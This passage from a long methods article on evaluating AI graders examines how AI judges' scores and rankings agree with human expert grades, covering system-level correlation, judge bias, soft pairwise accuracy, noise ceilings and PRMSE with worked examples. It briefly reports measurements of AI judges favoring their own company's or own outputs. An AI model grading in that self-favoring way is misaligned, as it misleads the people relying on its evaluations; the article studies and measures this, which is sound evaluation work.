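| o4-mini | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% |

The four categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The most accurate model, o3, was right on 54.0 percent of the proofs. The olympiad version of Gemini Deep Think chose the right category less often than o3 but had the smallest error, 18.4 percent or about 1.3 points, so its mistakes must have been smaller on average. The lowest error possible with only four grades is 3.9 percent.

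A grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro produces averages that correlate at 0.93 with the experts', but the model puts fewer than half of single proofs in the right category. The paper explains this gap in two ways. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors on single proofs, and the graders in the second test saw the problem and the solution but not the reference solution or guidelines. Because the tests differ in both ways, the gap doesn't measure the effect of averaging alone. In *RefGrader*, an analyzed reference solution and a rubric cut a similar grader's mean absolute error by about a third, which suggests that the missing information matters.

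A cleaner comparison would use the 840 proofs by the 14 models, which the automatic grader scored with all the information. Its most common mistake on these proofs was confusing incorrect proofs with partly correct ones. The two scores often differ by a single point, which counts as a full error in a category test but barely changes an average over 30 problems.

The wide spread in model performance also raises the system-level correlations. On the advanced problems, human experts gave six of the fifteen models in the paper's results between 2.9 and 7.1 percent of the points, and gave the best model 65.7 percent. A high Pearson correlation over that range shows that the grader can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is little evidence that the grader ranks the bottom six correctly. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.93 has a rough 95 percent interval of 0.79 to 0.98, so the 0.87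 for the internal systems may not reflect a real difference.

The researchers used human grades for all their main results. They recommend the automatic grader for assessing future models, with human checks whenever the grade of a particular proof matters.

### Averages that agree only moderately

Correlations between system averages can be well below 0.9. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 25 models each answered 20 prompts five times. Three AI models rated all 2,500 answers on five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of the answers. The 25 models' average human ratings and average AI ratings had a correlation of 0.51 over the five traits, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness.

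One reason is that the human averages were noisy. Each was based on only about 12 answers, and people often disagreed about single answers, with intraclass correlations from 0.18 to 0.43.

Another reason may be a bias in the AI ratings that affects whole systems. Across the 25 models, the average verbosity rating correlated with the average number of words per answer at 0.87 for the AI raters and 0.44 for the human raters. Part of that gap may come from noise in the human averages, but the AI raters may also treat length itself as verbosity. If so, they would overrate the verbosity of any model that writes long but relevant answers, and averaging over more answers would not remove this bias.

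### Ranking 63 systems with 48 overseers

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well overseers rank systems. Each of 48 overseers scored every answer that 63 systems gave to 500 requests, for a total of about 1.5 million scores. Eight overseers were reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single quality score. The other forty were ten general-purpose models, each prompted in four ways. The reference ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

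The best overseer was Qwen2.5-72B, which rated answers on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". It reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning that it ordered about one in twelve pairs of systems differently from the human ranking. Several reward models with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well, at 0.79 to 0.82. The rating format mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Scores from 0 to 100 and verbal ratings worked better than comparisons with a fixed answer by GPT-4, except with GPT-4o.

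Overseers who did better on RewardBench, the test of single verdicts from the section on kappa, were not always better at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues point out that an error count doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An overseer that makes few errors will still rank a system wrongly if most of those errors favor it. The comparison between the two tests isn't exact, though, because the prompts differed slightly and some reward models may have been tuned to do well on RewardBench.

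To measure bias directly, the researchers computed a win rate for each pair of systems, the share of requests on which one system's answer scored higher, excluding ties. They defined an overseer's bias toward a system as the average difference between that system's win rates according to the overseer and to human voters. Most of the overseers strongly overrated Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the overseers was 38th. Some models favored their own answers, but not consistently across the four ways of prompting them.

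Part of this apparent bias comes from exaggeration. Where people preferred the stronger system on 80 percent of requests, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it on more than 90 percent. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness. It looks like a bias toward strong systems and against weak ones, but it doesn't change how the systems rank. Gera and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each overseer's win rates and measured bias as the departure from that curve. Human voters differ in their tastes, which pulls the win rates from their votes toward 50 percent, so the overseers may look more decisive than they are.

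An overseer's tau correlated at −0.56 with the standard deviation of its corrected bias over all systems, and at 0.55 with its decisiveness. The two traits were nearly uncorrelated (−0.07), so together they account for about 58 percent of the variance in tau. An accuracy figure for single answers would not show either trait. However, the 48 overseers include four versions of each general-purpose model, so they provide less independent evidence than 48 unrelated overseers would.

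### Nine systems and five overseers

*JuStRank* took its human ranking from votes on other requests, so it couldn't compare people and overseers on the same answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, made that comparison using 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine systems. Five AI models each judged the same pairs of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Before collecting the results, the researchers predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8, in line with the common view that poor agreement on single answers still gives a good ranking.

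| Overseer | Kappa | Agreement when it picked a winner | Tau | Reversed pairs of systems (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

Kappa was indeed low, with a median of 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67. The kappas are lower than they would be for ordinary verdicts because the researchers had left out every vote for a tie, so each tie the overseers called counts as a disagreement. They called ties on 12 to 22 percent of the comparisons. The third column corrects for this using kappa and the share of ties, assuming that the votes were evenly split between the two sides of the screen.

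Flash-Lite and Haiku resemble case one above, since they disagree with the voter on about three answers in ten but still rank the systems almost as people do. To test whether the other three models' worse rankings come from random error or from bias, Han and Kim simulated overseers with the same share of ties and the same agreement rate as each model, but with disagreements placed at random. For all five models, the real tau was within the range that covered 95 percent of the simulations.

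This doesn't show that the disagreements are random. Nine systems form only 36 pairs. Three had no votes and the other 33 had about 120 each, so random error alone can produce very different rankings. For a model like GPT-6 Luna, whose verdicts are close to coin flips, almost any tau is plausible. A biased overseer and an unlucky one can easily have the same tau, and telling them apart would take more systems.

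Grouping the nine systems by the company that made them gives more votes per comparison. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each overseer preferred each company's systems than the human voters did.

| Company (human ranks of its systems) | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Luna | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (1, 4) | +8 | +9 | +13 | −11 | +16 |
| OpenAI (2, 3) | −2 | 0 | +10 | −7 | +13 |
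| Alibaba (5) | −19 | −17 | −3 | −15 | −6 |
| Mistral (6) | −16 | −15 | −7 | −13 | −11 |
| Anthropic (7, 8, 9) | +10 | +7 | −10 | +25 | −11 |

Random error pulls win rates toward 50 percent, so it should lower the best systems' win rates and raise the worst systems'. That could explain why Opus and Sonnet raised the win rates of Anthropic's systems, but not why they also raised those of Google's. Both overseers ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people ranked it seventh. Han and Kim conclude that the overseers' preferences are systematic and differ from one overseer to another.

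They also report that Flash-Lite, a Google model, favors Google's systems. This may be decisiveness rather than favoritism, because Flash-Lite raised the companies that people ranked highest and lowered the others, and Haiku, an Anthropic model, did so to nearly the same extent. The correction Gera and colleagues used would help distinguish the two.

More verdicts help only some overseers identify the system that humans prefer. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, the researchers drew repeated samples to find how many verdicts an overseer needs to agree with that preference 95 percent of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Luna failed to reach 95 percent on 16 pairs with any sample size up to 100, Opus on eight and Sonnet on six. On those pairs, the win rates from their verdicts were either on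 the wrong side of 50 percent, where more verdicts cannot help, or too close to it for 100 verdicts to be enough.

Adding a second overseer from another company doesn't guarantee correct conclusions either. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the conclusion from human votes on 22 of the 23 pairs, and both were wrong about the same one. Requiring agreement with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only eight pairs. Without human votes, a researcher couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

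All of these figures concern preferences, not grades. A vote records which answer one user liked better, but not whether either was good or how much they differed. Opus and Sonnet, the larger Claude models, may have had lower agreement because they give more weight to correctness than casual users do, although Han and Kim did not test this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor result.

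### Soft pairwise accuracy

If no systems are tied, tau is just another way of writing pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the overseer and the experts put in the same order:

tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

Both treat a pair of nearly equal systems like a pair that everyone can tell apart. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed a version that takes the graders' certainty into account. It uses a p-value for each pair of systems, computed separately from the experts' grades and from the overseer's scores:

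1. Average each system's scores and subtract the second system's average from the first's.
2. For each task, decide at random whether to swap the two systems' scores. Then compute the difference between the averages again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

A p-value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, and one near 1 means that it is clearly worse. A value near 0.5 means that the scores can't distinguish the two. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) compares the two p-values for every pair of systems:

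SPA = average of 1 − |expert p-value − overseer p-value|

| Expert p-value | Overseer p-value | Credit in pairwise accuracy | Credit in SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 |

In the second and third rows, the overseer's scores barely distinguish the systems. Pairwise accuracy drops from 1 in the second row to 0 in the third, while SPA hardly changes. In the last row, the overseer picks the same winner as the experts, but SPA is lower because the overseer's scores favor that winner with far more certainty than the experts' grades do.

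Pairwise accuracy also produces many ties between overseers. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so only 92 values are possible, and most overseers fall in a narrow part of that range. In the 2022 English–German data from WMT, 21 automatic measures had only 11 different pairwise accuracies, and five measures shared the value 0.769. SPA gave each of the 21 a different value. Across six datasets, SPA produced 31 percent more statistically significant differences between measures than pairwise accuracy did. Thompson and colleagues also found that SPA's results changed less when they removed systems or translations. They relied on such tests because nobody knows the true ranking of the measures.

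WMT had used pairwise accuracy since 2021, partly because outlying systems had too much influence on Pearson correlation. It switched to SPA in 2024 and kept it in 2025, when about 20 translation systems competed in each language pair. Lavie and colleagues report that large AI models were strong on systems and weak on single translations in 2025, which fits the pattern of case one. However, the system and single-translation rankings use different statistics, and tied scores matter much only for single translations. IWSLT's Speech Translation Metrics track, a similar competition for spoken language, uses SPA for systems and tau-b within each source. Its organizers describe the tau-b comparison as a test of picking the best translation.

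SPA has a high baseline. An overseer with a p-value of 0.5 for every pair gets at least 0.50, and more if the experts are uncertain. The p-values also depend on the number of answers. For example, if an overseer's scores are less noisy than the experts' grades, then with 30 answers per system the experts' p-value for a pair might be 0.30 and the overseer's 0.01. The overseer would get only 0.71 for that pair, even if it ranked the two systems correctly. With thousands of answers, nearly all p-values for systems that really differ approach 0 or 1, and SPA becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy. An overseer biased toward one system then gets almost no credit for the pairs that the bias reverses, because its p-values are near 0 where the experts' are near 1, or vice versa.

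## How noise in expert grades limits agreement

So far we have treated the expert grades as correct, but another expert would often give different ones. Suppose a second expert gives the eight proofs 0, 2, 4, 2, 5, 3, 7 and 5. The mean is still 3.5, and the correlation between the two experts' grades is 0.78.

| Pearson correlation | With the first expert | With the second expert | With the average of both |
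|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Compressed | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| One-blunder | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The lenient overseer no longer looks perfect. The second expert may have made mistakes that the overseer avoided, or the overseer may have repeated the first expert's mistakes. Researchers need a model of the experts' errors to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the overseer.

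### True scores and the ceiling

Classical test theory, the standard model in educational testing, splits each grade into two parts:

grade = true score + error

The true score is the average grade that an unlimited number of equally qualified experts would give the answer. The error is one expert's departure from it. The model assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to other experts' errors. For an average of m experts' grades, this gives

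reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error / m)

Two experts' grades have only the true score in common, so if the experts are equally accurate, their correlation equals the reliability of a single grade. (An intraclass correlation estimates the same quantity, and the Spearman–Brown formula extends it to averages.)

A perfect overseer would report the true scores. Its correlation with the reference grades follows in three steps.

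1. The error is unrelated to the true score, so the covariance of the true scores with the reference grades is just the variance of the true scores.
2. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives variance of true scores / (SD of true scores × SD of reference grades), which simplifies to SD of true scores / SD of reference grades.
3. The square of that ratio is the reliability, so the highest correlation an overseer can expect is √reliability.

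If a single grade has a reliability of 0.5, the agreement ceiling is 0.71 with one expert per answer, 0.82 with two and 0.89 with four.

The same noise lowers the correlation of an imperfect overseer. If its errors are unrelated to the experts', then

observed correlation = correlation with the true scores × √reliability

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) show how large it can be in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*. They simulated 10,000 answers with known true scores, and an automatic scorer whose correlation with those scores was 0.91. The same scorer's correlation with the average of two raters was 0.86 when the raters correlated at 0.8 with each other, and 0.69 when they correlated at only 0.4. The formula predicts both figures.

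Noise can't explain every low correlation, however. In Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics essays, human markers correlated at 0.05 with one another. The average of five markers therefore has a reliability of about 0.21, which limits the correlation between any other set of scores and that average to about 0.46. The AI committee's correlation with the average was far lower, at 0.03. But 55 essays are too few to rule out that the markers' true correlation with one another was zero, in which case the limit would also be zero.

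### Limits for other statistics

Noise in expert grades sets a minimum for mean absolute error (MAE). Even a perfect overseer's scores differ from the expert grades by the experts' errors, so its MAE is the average size of those errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, this is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times their standard deviation. For example, if experts' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the minimum MAE is about 1.2 points with one expert per answer and 0.6 when four experts' grades are averaged.

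The MAE floor can be close to the MAE from giving every answer the same score. If grades and their errors both follow bell curves, the floor is √(1 − reliability) times the MAE of the best constant score. With a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect overseer's MAE is only 29 percent lower than that of an overseer who gives every answer that constant score.

The ceiling for system averages is usually higher, because averaging over answers also averages out expert error. Let B be the variance between systems, W the variance in true scores among one system's answers and V the error variance of a single grade. With n answers per system and one expert grade for each,

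reliability of system averages = (B + W/n) / (B + W/n + V/n)

W/n counts as true variance because the overseer and the experts score the same answers. With B = 1 and W = 9, as in the earlier example, and V = 10, the ceiling is 0.71 for single answers, 0.89 for averages of 30 answers and 0.96 for averages of 100. These ceilings assume the experts have no bias for or against whole systems. If such a bias added a variance of 0.25 to the experts' system averages, the ceiling would stay below 0.90 no matter how many answers they graded.

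Rank statistics have no such simple formula. A Pearson ceiling can be computed from two variances, but Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs the noise reverses, and therefore on how many answers have nearly the same true score. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r), so a Pearson ceiling of 0.71 corresponds to a tau of 0.50. A perfect overseer would then disagree with a single expert about the order of one pair in four. Real proof grades often pile up at 0 and 7 and contain many ties, so a simulation is safer:

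1. Estimate the variances of the true scores and the errors from answers with at least two expert grades.
2. Draw true scores from a distribution with the right variance and a realistic shape.
3. Add random errors, round to the grading scale and average the simulated experts' grades as in the real study.
4. Compute the statistic between the true scores and these reference grades, and repeat many times.

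For statistics that give credit for ties, such as acc_eq, the simulated overseer should also round its scores as a real one would.

### Why experts' agreement with each other is not the ceiling

A perfect overseer would agree with an expert more closely than two experts agree with each other, because only the expert's grades would contain noise. If a single grade has a reliability of 0.5, two experts' grades correlate at 0.50, but a perfect overseer's scores correlate with either expert's grades at 0.71. Many papers therefore set the limit too low when they treat the agreement between two experts as the best result an overseer could get.

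Uto derives two reference values for QWK from this model. The theoretical ceiling is the highest QWK a perfect scoring model could reach. QWK equals Pearson's r when the means and spreads match, so this ceiling is about √reliability of the reference grades. The human-like ceiling is the QWK of a model whose errors are as large as one human rater's but independent of them:

human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one grade × reliability of the reference grades)

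When a single grade has a reliability of 0.5 and each essay has two raters, the theoretical ceiling is 0.82, the human-like ceiling is 0.58, and the QWK between the two raters is at most 0.50. The human-like ceiling is higher than the QWK between raters because the model's scores are compared with the average of the two raters' scores, which is less noisy than one rater's score.

An overseer who reports the exact true scores gets a QWK slightly below the theoretical ceiling, because true scores are less spread out than noisy grades and QWK is lower when the spreads differ. The overseer's QWK is 2 × reliability / (1 + reliability), which is 0.80 in this example, compared with a ceiling of 0.82. To reach the ceiling, the overseer would have to exaggerate the differences between answers.

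Uto tested the formulas on simulated essays with known true scores from 0 to 10. In each trial, two raters with random errors scored 1,000 essays, and the rounded average of their scores was the reference. The table shows averages over 100 trials.

| SD of rater error | QWK of the true scores | Estimated theoretical ceiling | Human-like ceiling | QWK between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
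| 1 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.919 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.482 |

The estimated ceiling is always within about 0.01 of the QWK that perfect scores achieved. The QWK between raters is a reasonable substitute for this estimate when the raters make small errors, but it is far too low when they make large ones.

The difference matters for real essays. ASAP is a public collection of student essays on eight topics, and ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners with separate scores for six traits, such as grammar. Both have two human scores per essay. The table gives the average QWK across topics for ASAP and across traits for ELLIPSE.

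| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Between the two raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Standard model (BERT) | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, the standard model falls short of the human-like ceiling, so it is less accurate than one human rater. It still agrees with the reference scores better than the two raters agree with each other, which could be mistaken for better-than-human scoring. The stronger models exceed the human-like ceiling on both datasets and could still improve by more than 0.1. Their results aren't strictly comparable with the ceilings, because the ASAP model's researchers seem to have combined the two human scores differently on some topics, and the ELLIPSE model's researchers divided the essays differently.

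### Comparing overseers and people on equal terms

Researchers often measure an overseer's agreement with the average grade of several experts, then compare it with the agreement between pairs of experts. This gives the overseer a less noisy target than the individual experts have. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch can reverse a conclusion. Three people rated each of 1,182 AI answers to everyday, health and finance questions in eight Indian languages. Five AI models scored the same answers for task quality, which has checkable requirements, and for two criteria that are more subjective.

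For task quality, the models' average correlation with a single rater was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between two raters. Their correlation with the mean of the three raters was 0.519, apparently better than the agreement between two raters.

The attenuation formula accounts for the whole increase in correlation. If a single rater's reliability is 0.474, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.730, so the correlation should rise by a factor of √(0.730/0.474), from 0.418 to 0.519. Dividing either correlation by its ceiling, the square root of the corresponding reliability, gives 0.61 as the models' correlation with the true scores. A single human rater's correlation with the true scores would be √0.474, or 0.69.

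Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the mismatch by holding out one rater at a time. They compare that rater and each model with the same target, the average of the other two raters. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are the correlations in the last three rows.

| Correlation | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model and one rater | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
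| Two raters | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| One model and two-rater average | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Held-out rater and two-rater average | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Average of five models and two-rater average | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

On equal terms, the typical model is somewhat worse than a human rater at judging task quality and much worse on the other two criteria. Averaging the five models' scores helps, but the average still does worse than a single person on the subjective criteria. The five-model average had seemed to beat humans on all three criteria when it was compared with the mean of all three raters, while the raters were compared with each other in pairs.

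The target must exclude the held-out person's own grade, which would inflate the correlation. If a single grade has a reliability of 0.5, one rater's grades correlate at 0.58 with the average of two other raters, but at 0.82 with the average of all three. The alternative annotator test, covered in the next section, also holds out one person at a time.

In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) had two people grade 65 solutions from 0 to 5 and then reconciled the grades. The two people's original grades correlated at 0.49. The researchers' best AI system wrote feedback on each solution, which other models turned into grades. These grades correlated with the reconciled grades at 0.57 or higher, depending on which model did the grading. They conclude that the best systems match or slightly exceed agreement between people. The comparison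 is mismatched because the 0.49 measures one person's agreement with another, not with the reconciled grades.

If the reconciled grades are about as reliable as an average of two grades, we would expect a single human-like grader to reach 0.57 too. The AI system therefore seems to be about as accurate as one person. This estimate is generous, because its 0.57 was the best result from 40 combinations of model and instructions, and the researchers had used about half of the solutions to develop the instructions.

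Some studies report both the held-out comparison and the ceiling. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected about 17 ratings for each pairing of a gender with a phrase such as "a chiseled jawline." They compared AI models with a typical held-out person and with the square root of the reliability of the average rating. The paper calls both values ceilings, but only the second is the limit set by measurement noise. A model can exceed the held-out value, and several did for some gender categories.

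### One correction worked through

The attenuation formula also works in reverse. Dividing an overseer's observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of its correlation with the true scores:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability of the reference grades

In *Execution and Evaluation*, a study of how AI affects the labor market, Gan (2026) used an AI model to score 19,265 descriptions of job tasks. A high score meant that the task mainly involved producing something, and a low score meant that it mainly involved judging work. To check the scores, four people rated a random sample of 200 descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100.

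1. The average of the four coders had a reliability of 0.788.
2. Its square root is 0.89, so no scorer could expect a higher correlation with that average.
3. The model's observed correlation was 0.806, and 0.806 / 0.888 is about 0.91.

The 95 percent interval for the observed correlation is 0.745 to 0.857. Dividing both ends by the ceiling gives 0.84 to 0.97, but this assumes the reliability is known exactly, so the real interval is wider.

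The choice of intraclass correlation affects the result slightly. Gan used absolute agreement, which counts differences in the coders' severity as error, but those differences can't lower a correlation here because all four coders rated every description. The coders' average correlation with each other, 0.522, implies a reliability of 0.81 for their mean and a corrected correlation of 0.89.

Holding out each coder in turn provides a check that needs no correction. Each coder's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.54 and 0.67 (mean 0.63). The model's correlation with the same four averages was between 0.75 and 0.81 (mean 0.78). The true-score model predicts both means almost exactly, which supports using it here.

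When measuring how good the overseer's scores are, the correlation does not need to be corrected for random noise in those scores. Also dividing by the square root of the overseer's reliability would estimate the correlation after averaging unlimited repeated scores from the same overseer. That estimate can help in deciding whether repeated scoring is worthwhile, but it overstates the quality of a single score.

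### Correcting squared error

A corrected correlation is still blind to offset and compression. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), developed by educational measurement researchers, corrects squared error instead:

PRMSE = 1 − mean squared error against the true scores / variance of the true scores

A PRMSE of 1 means that the overseer reproduces the true scores. At 0, it does no better than giving every answer the average true score, and below 0 it does worse. Nobody can observe the true scores, but if two experts grade every answer, the calculation needs only their grades:

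1. For each answer, square the difference between the two experts' grades. Half the average of these squares is the error variance of a single grade, because the difference contains two independent errors.
2. Divide it by two to get the error variance of the experts' average.
3. Subtract that from the variance of the experts' averages. What remains is the variance of the true scores.
4. Subtract the same amount from the overseer's MSE against the experts' averages. What remains is its MSE against the true scores.

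For the eight proofs, the squared differences between the two experts add up to 14. The error variance is therefore 0.875 for one expert and about 0.44 for the average of both. The variance of the averages is 3.56, which leaves a variance of 3.125 for the true scores.

| | MSE against the average | MSE after subtracting expert error | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Compressed | 2.19 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
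| One-blunder | 4.19 | 3.75 | −0.20 |

PRMSE makes results easier to compare across datasets with different amounts of noise. In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, the uncorrected version of this statistic, R², ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 for a single automatic scorer, depending on which raters supplied the reference. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80. A common alternative is to subtract the scorer's correlation with a human from the correlation between two humans, but the result still varied with the raters, from −0.05 to −0.30.

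The correction doesn't affect the ranking of overseers tested against the same grades, because it subtracts the same amount from each one's MSE. For this correction, Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 answers with two grades each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. They found that the number of double-graded answers matters, not their share of the dataset. These answers must be a random sample, and the grading should rotate among many raters so that individual biases become random error. Few studies of AI overseers have close to this many double-graded answers. Ospanov and colleagues, for example, had 48 proofs with two expert grades.

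Casabianca et al. note that there is no widely accepted threshold for a large enough PRMSE, and they set out to develop rules of thumb for an English proficiency exam.

### Values above 1 and shared errors

Corrected values can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. This usually happens because reliability was underestimated from a small sample. Suppose the real reliability is 0.64, but the estimate from a sample of 50 answers is 0.49, which can easily happen by chance. The estimated ceiling then drops from 0.80 to 0.70, and an overseer with an observed correlation of 0.76 gets a corrected value of 1.09 instead of 0.95. PRMSE can fail in the same way. In one of Loukina and colleagues' simulations, with 100 double-graded answers and raters who rarely agreed, some values were around 1.6. Reporting such results as 1 would hide the evidence that the estimates are imprecise.

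An overseer that shares the experts' errors can also exceed the ceiling. The lenient overseer's scores are the first expert's grades plus one point. Dividing its correlation of 1.00 with that expert by the single-expert ceiling of 0.88 gives 1.13. If its scores contain all of the first expert's errors, its correlation with the true scores is 0.88 and its PRMSE should be 0.40. The calculation gives 0.68 because it subtracts expert error from the overseer's MSE as if the overseer had made none of the same mistakes. An overseer trained on one expert's grades and tested on more grades from that expert could look better than it is for the same reason.

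Errors shared by all experts are harder to detect. The true score in this model is the experts' long-run average, so it includes any mistake they all make. Suppose differences in actual quality give the grades a variance of 4, a shared tendency to overrate polished writing adds 1, and the experts' individual errors add 5. Two experts' grades then correlate at 0.50, so the calculated ceilings are the same as for a 0.50 correlation with no shared error.

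| Experts per answer | Calculated ceiling | Overseer who reports actual quality | Overseer who shares the experts' bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The overseer with the same bias as the experts gets a corrected correlation of 1.00, although its correlation with actual quality is only 0.89. The overseer who judges quality perfectly gets a lower corrected correlation. Adding experts from the same pool would not fix this, because they would all share the bias. Uto also warns that if raters share biases, an ideal model's real ceiling may be lower than the calculated one. Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from outside the grading, such as answers with known flaws or experts trained elsewhere.

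Overseers can also share errors with each other. On Mukherjee and colleagues' two subjective criteria, the five models correlated with one another at about 0.35, roughly as much as the human raters did with one another. The models correlated much less with the human raters. High agreement among overseers is therefore not evidence that they correlate highly with the experts' true scores.

### Disagreement that is not error

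The true-score model treats every difference between experts as error, but experts can also disagree because they have different, defensible standards. If half of them give an incomplete proof 2 points because the main step is missing, and the other half give it 6 because the gap is easy to repair, the true score is 4, a grade none of them would give. Gan's coders differed by an average of 23.8 points out of 100 on the same description, and the paper concludes that no single correct value exists for each task. The corrected correlation of about 0.9 therefore measures agreement with the coders' average opinion, not with a correct value. The next section discusses research on rating indeterminacy, which deals with such cases.

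Grouping the answers by how much people agree on them helps show which problem is present. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues did this in *Beyond correlation* (2024) with MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient similar to kappa. Over about 10,000 items, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's majority label over repeated runs, so the model seemed as good as a person.

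| Items | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make a model falsely appear to match the human majority, and they show the same effect with simulated labels. When two people disagree on an item, their agreement on that item is zero, so even a random third label can't agree with them less. A random labeler therefore looks better than it is on a dataset with many disputed items.

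But the human figures in the lower two rows are a poor standard for the model. Alpha among people is 1.00 on the unanimous items only because the researchers chose items on which everyone agreed, and another person would probably disagree on some. The comparison over all items is also flawed because it compares agreement between two majority labels with agreement between individuals. The most useful evidence is the model's own result on the unanimous items. It disagreed with all five people on 11 percent of them, and on 20 percent in a similar dataset, SNLI. Noise in the human labels can hardly explain those errors, though a better prompt might have avoided some, since the researchers did not optimize theirs.

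For subjective ratings, Elangovan and colleagues also propose comparing distributions. They group answers by their median human rating and, within each group, measure the distance between the distribution of all human ratings and that of the overseer's ratings. An overseer does well on this measure if it reproduces the range of human opinion, so there is no need to assume one correct score. But the measure can miss errors on individual answers, for instance if everyone gives one answer a 1 and the overseer gives it a 4. The researchers therefore recommend it only alongside results for answers on which people agree.

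Stable differences between experts also make the ceiling uncertain. Researchers who predict brain activity have the same problem, because repeated recordings of the response to one image or film differ. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) tests five common ways to estimate the ceiling, using simulated recordings with a known ceiling and real brain scans. When repeated recordings differed only by random noise, the standard methods for averaged recordings worked well, although their estimates were somewhat too high when the real ceiling was low and there was little data.

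The methods underestimated the ceiling when the recordings came from people whose brains responded differently. They counted each person's stable way of responding as noise, although a model could in principle learn it. This error shrinks as the average includes more recordings. Noise shared between recordings made every estimate too high, just as shared expert errors do.

The right ceiling on agreement with expert grades depends on what the overseer should predict. If it should predict the average grade of one particular panel, it could learn the members' stable preferences and exceed the usual ceiling, even if that ceiling was calculated correctly. If it should predict the judgment of qualified experts in general, those preferences are noise and the usual ceiling applies.

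When only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. For Gan's four coders, treated as a fixed panel, the range would be 0.81 to 0.91.

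## Matching the statistic to the use of the scores

Which of the three invented overseers is best depends on the statistic. The table lists the main statistics. Every row uses only the first expert's grades, except the PRMSE row, which uses both experts' grades.

| Statistic | Lenient | Compressed | One-blunder | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.49 | Lenient |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.41 | Lenient |
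| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 | Lenient |
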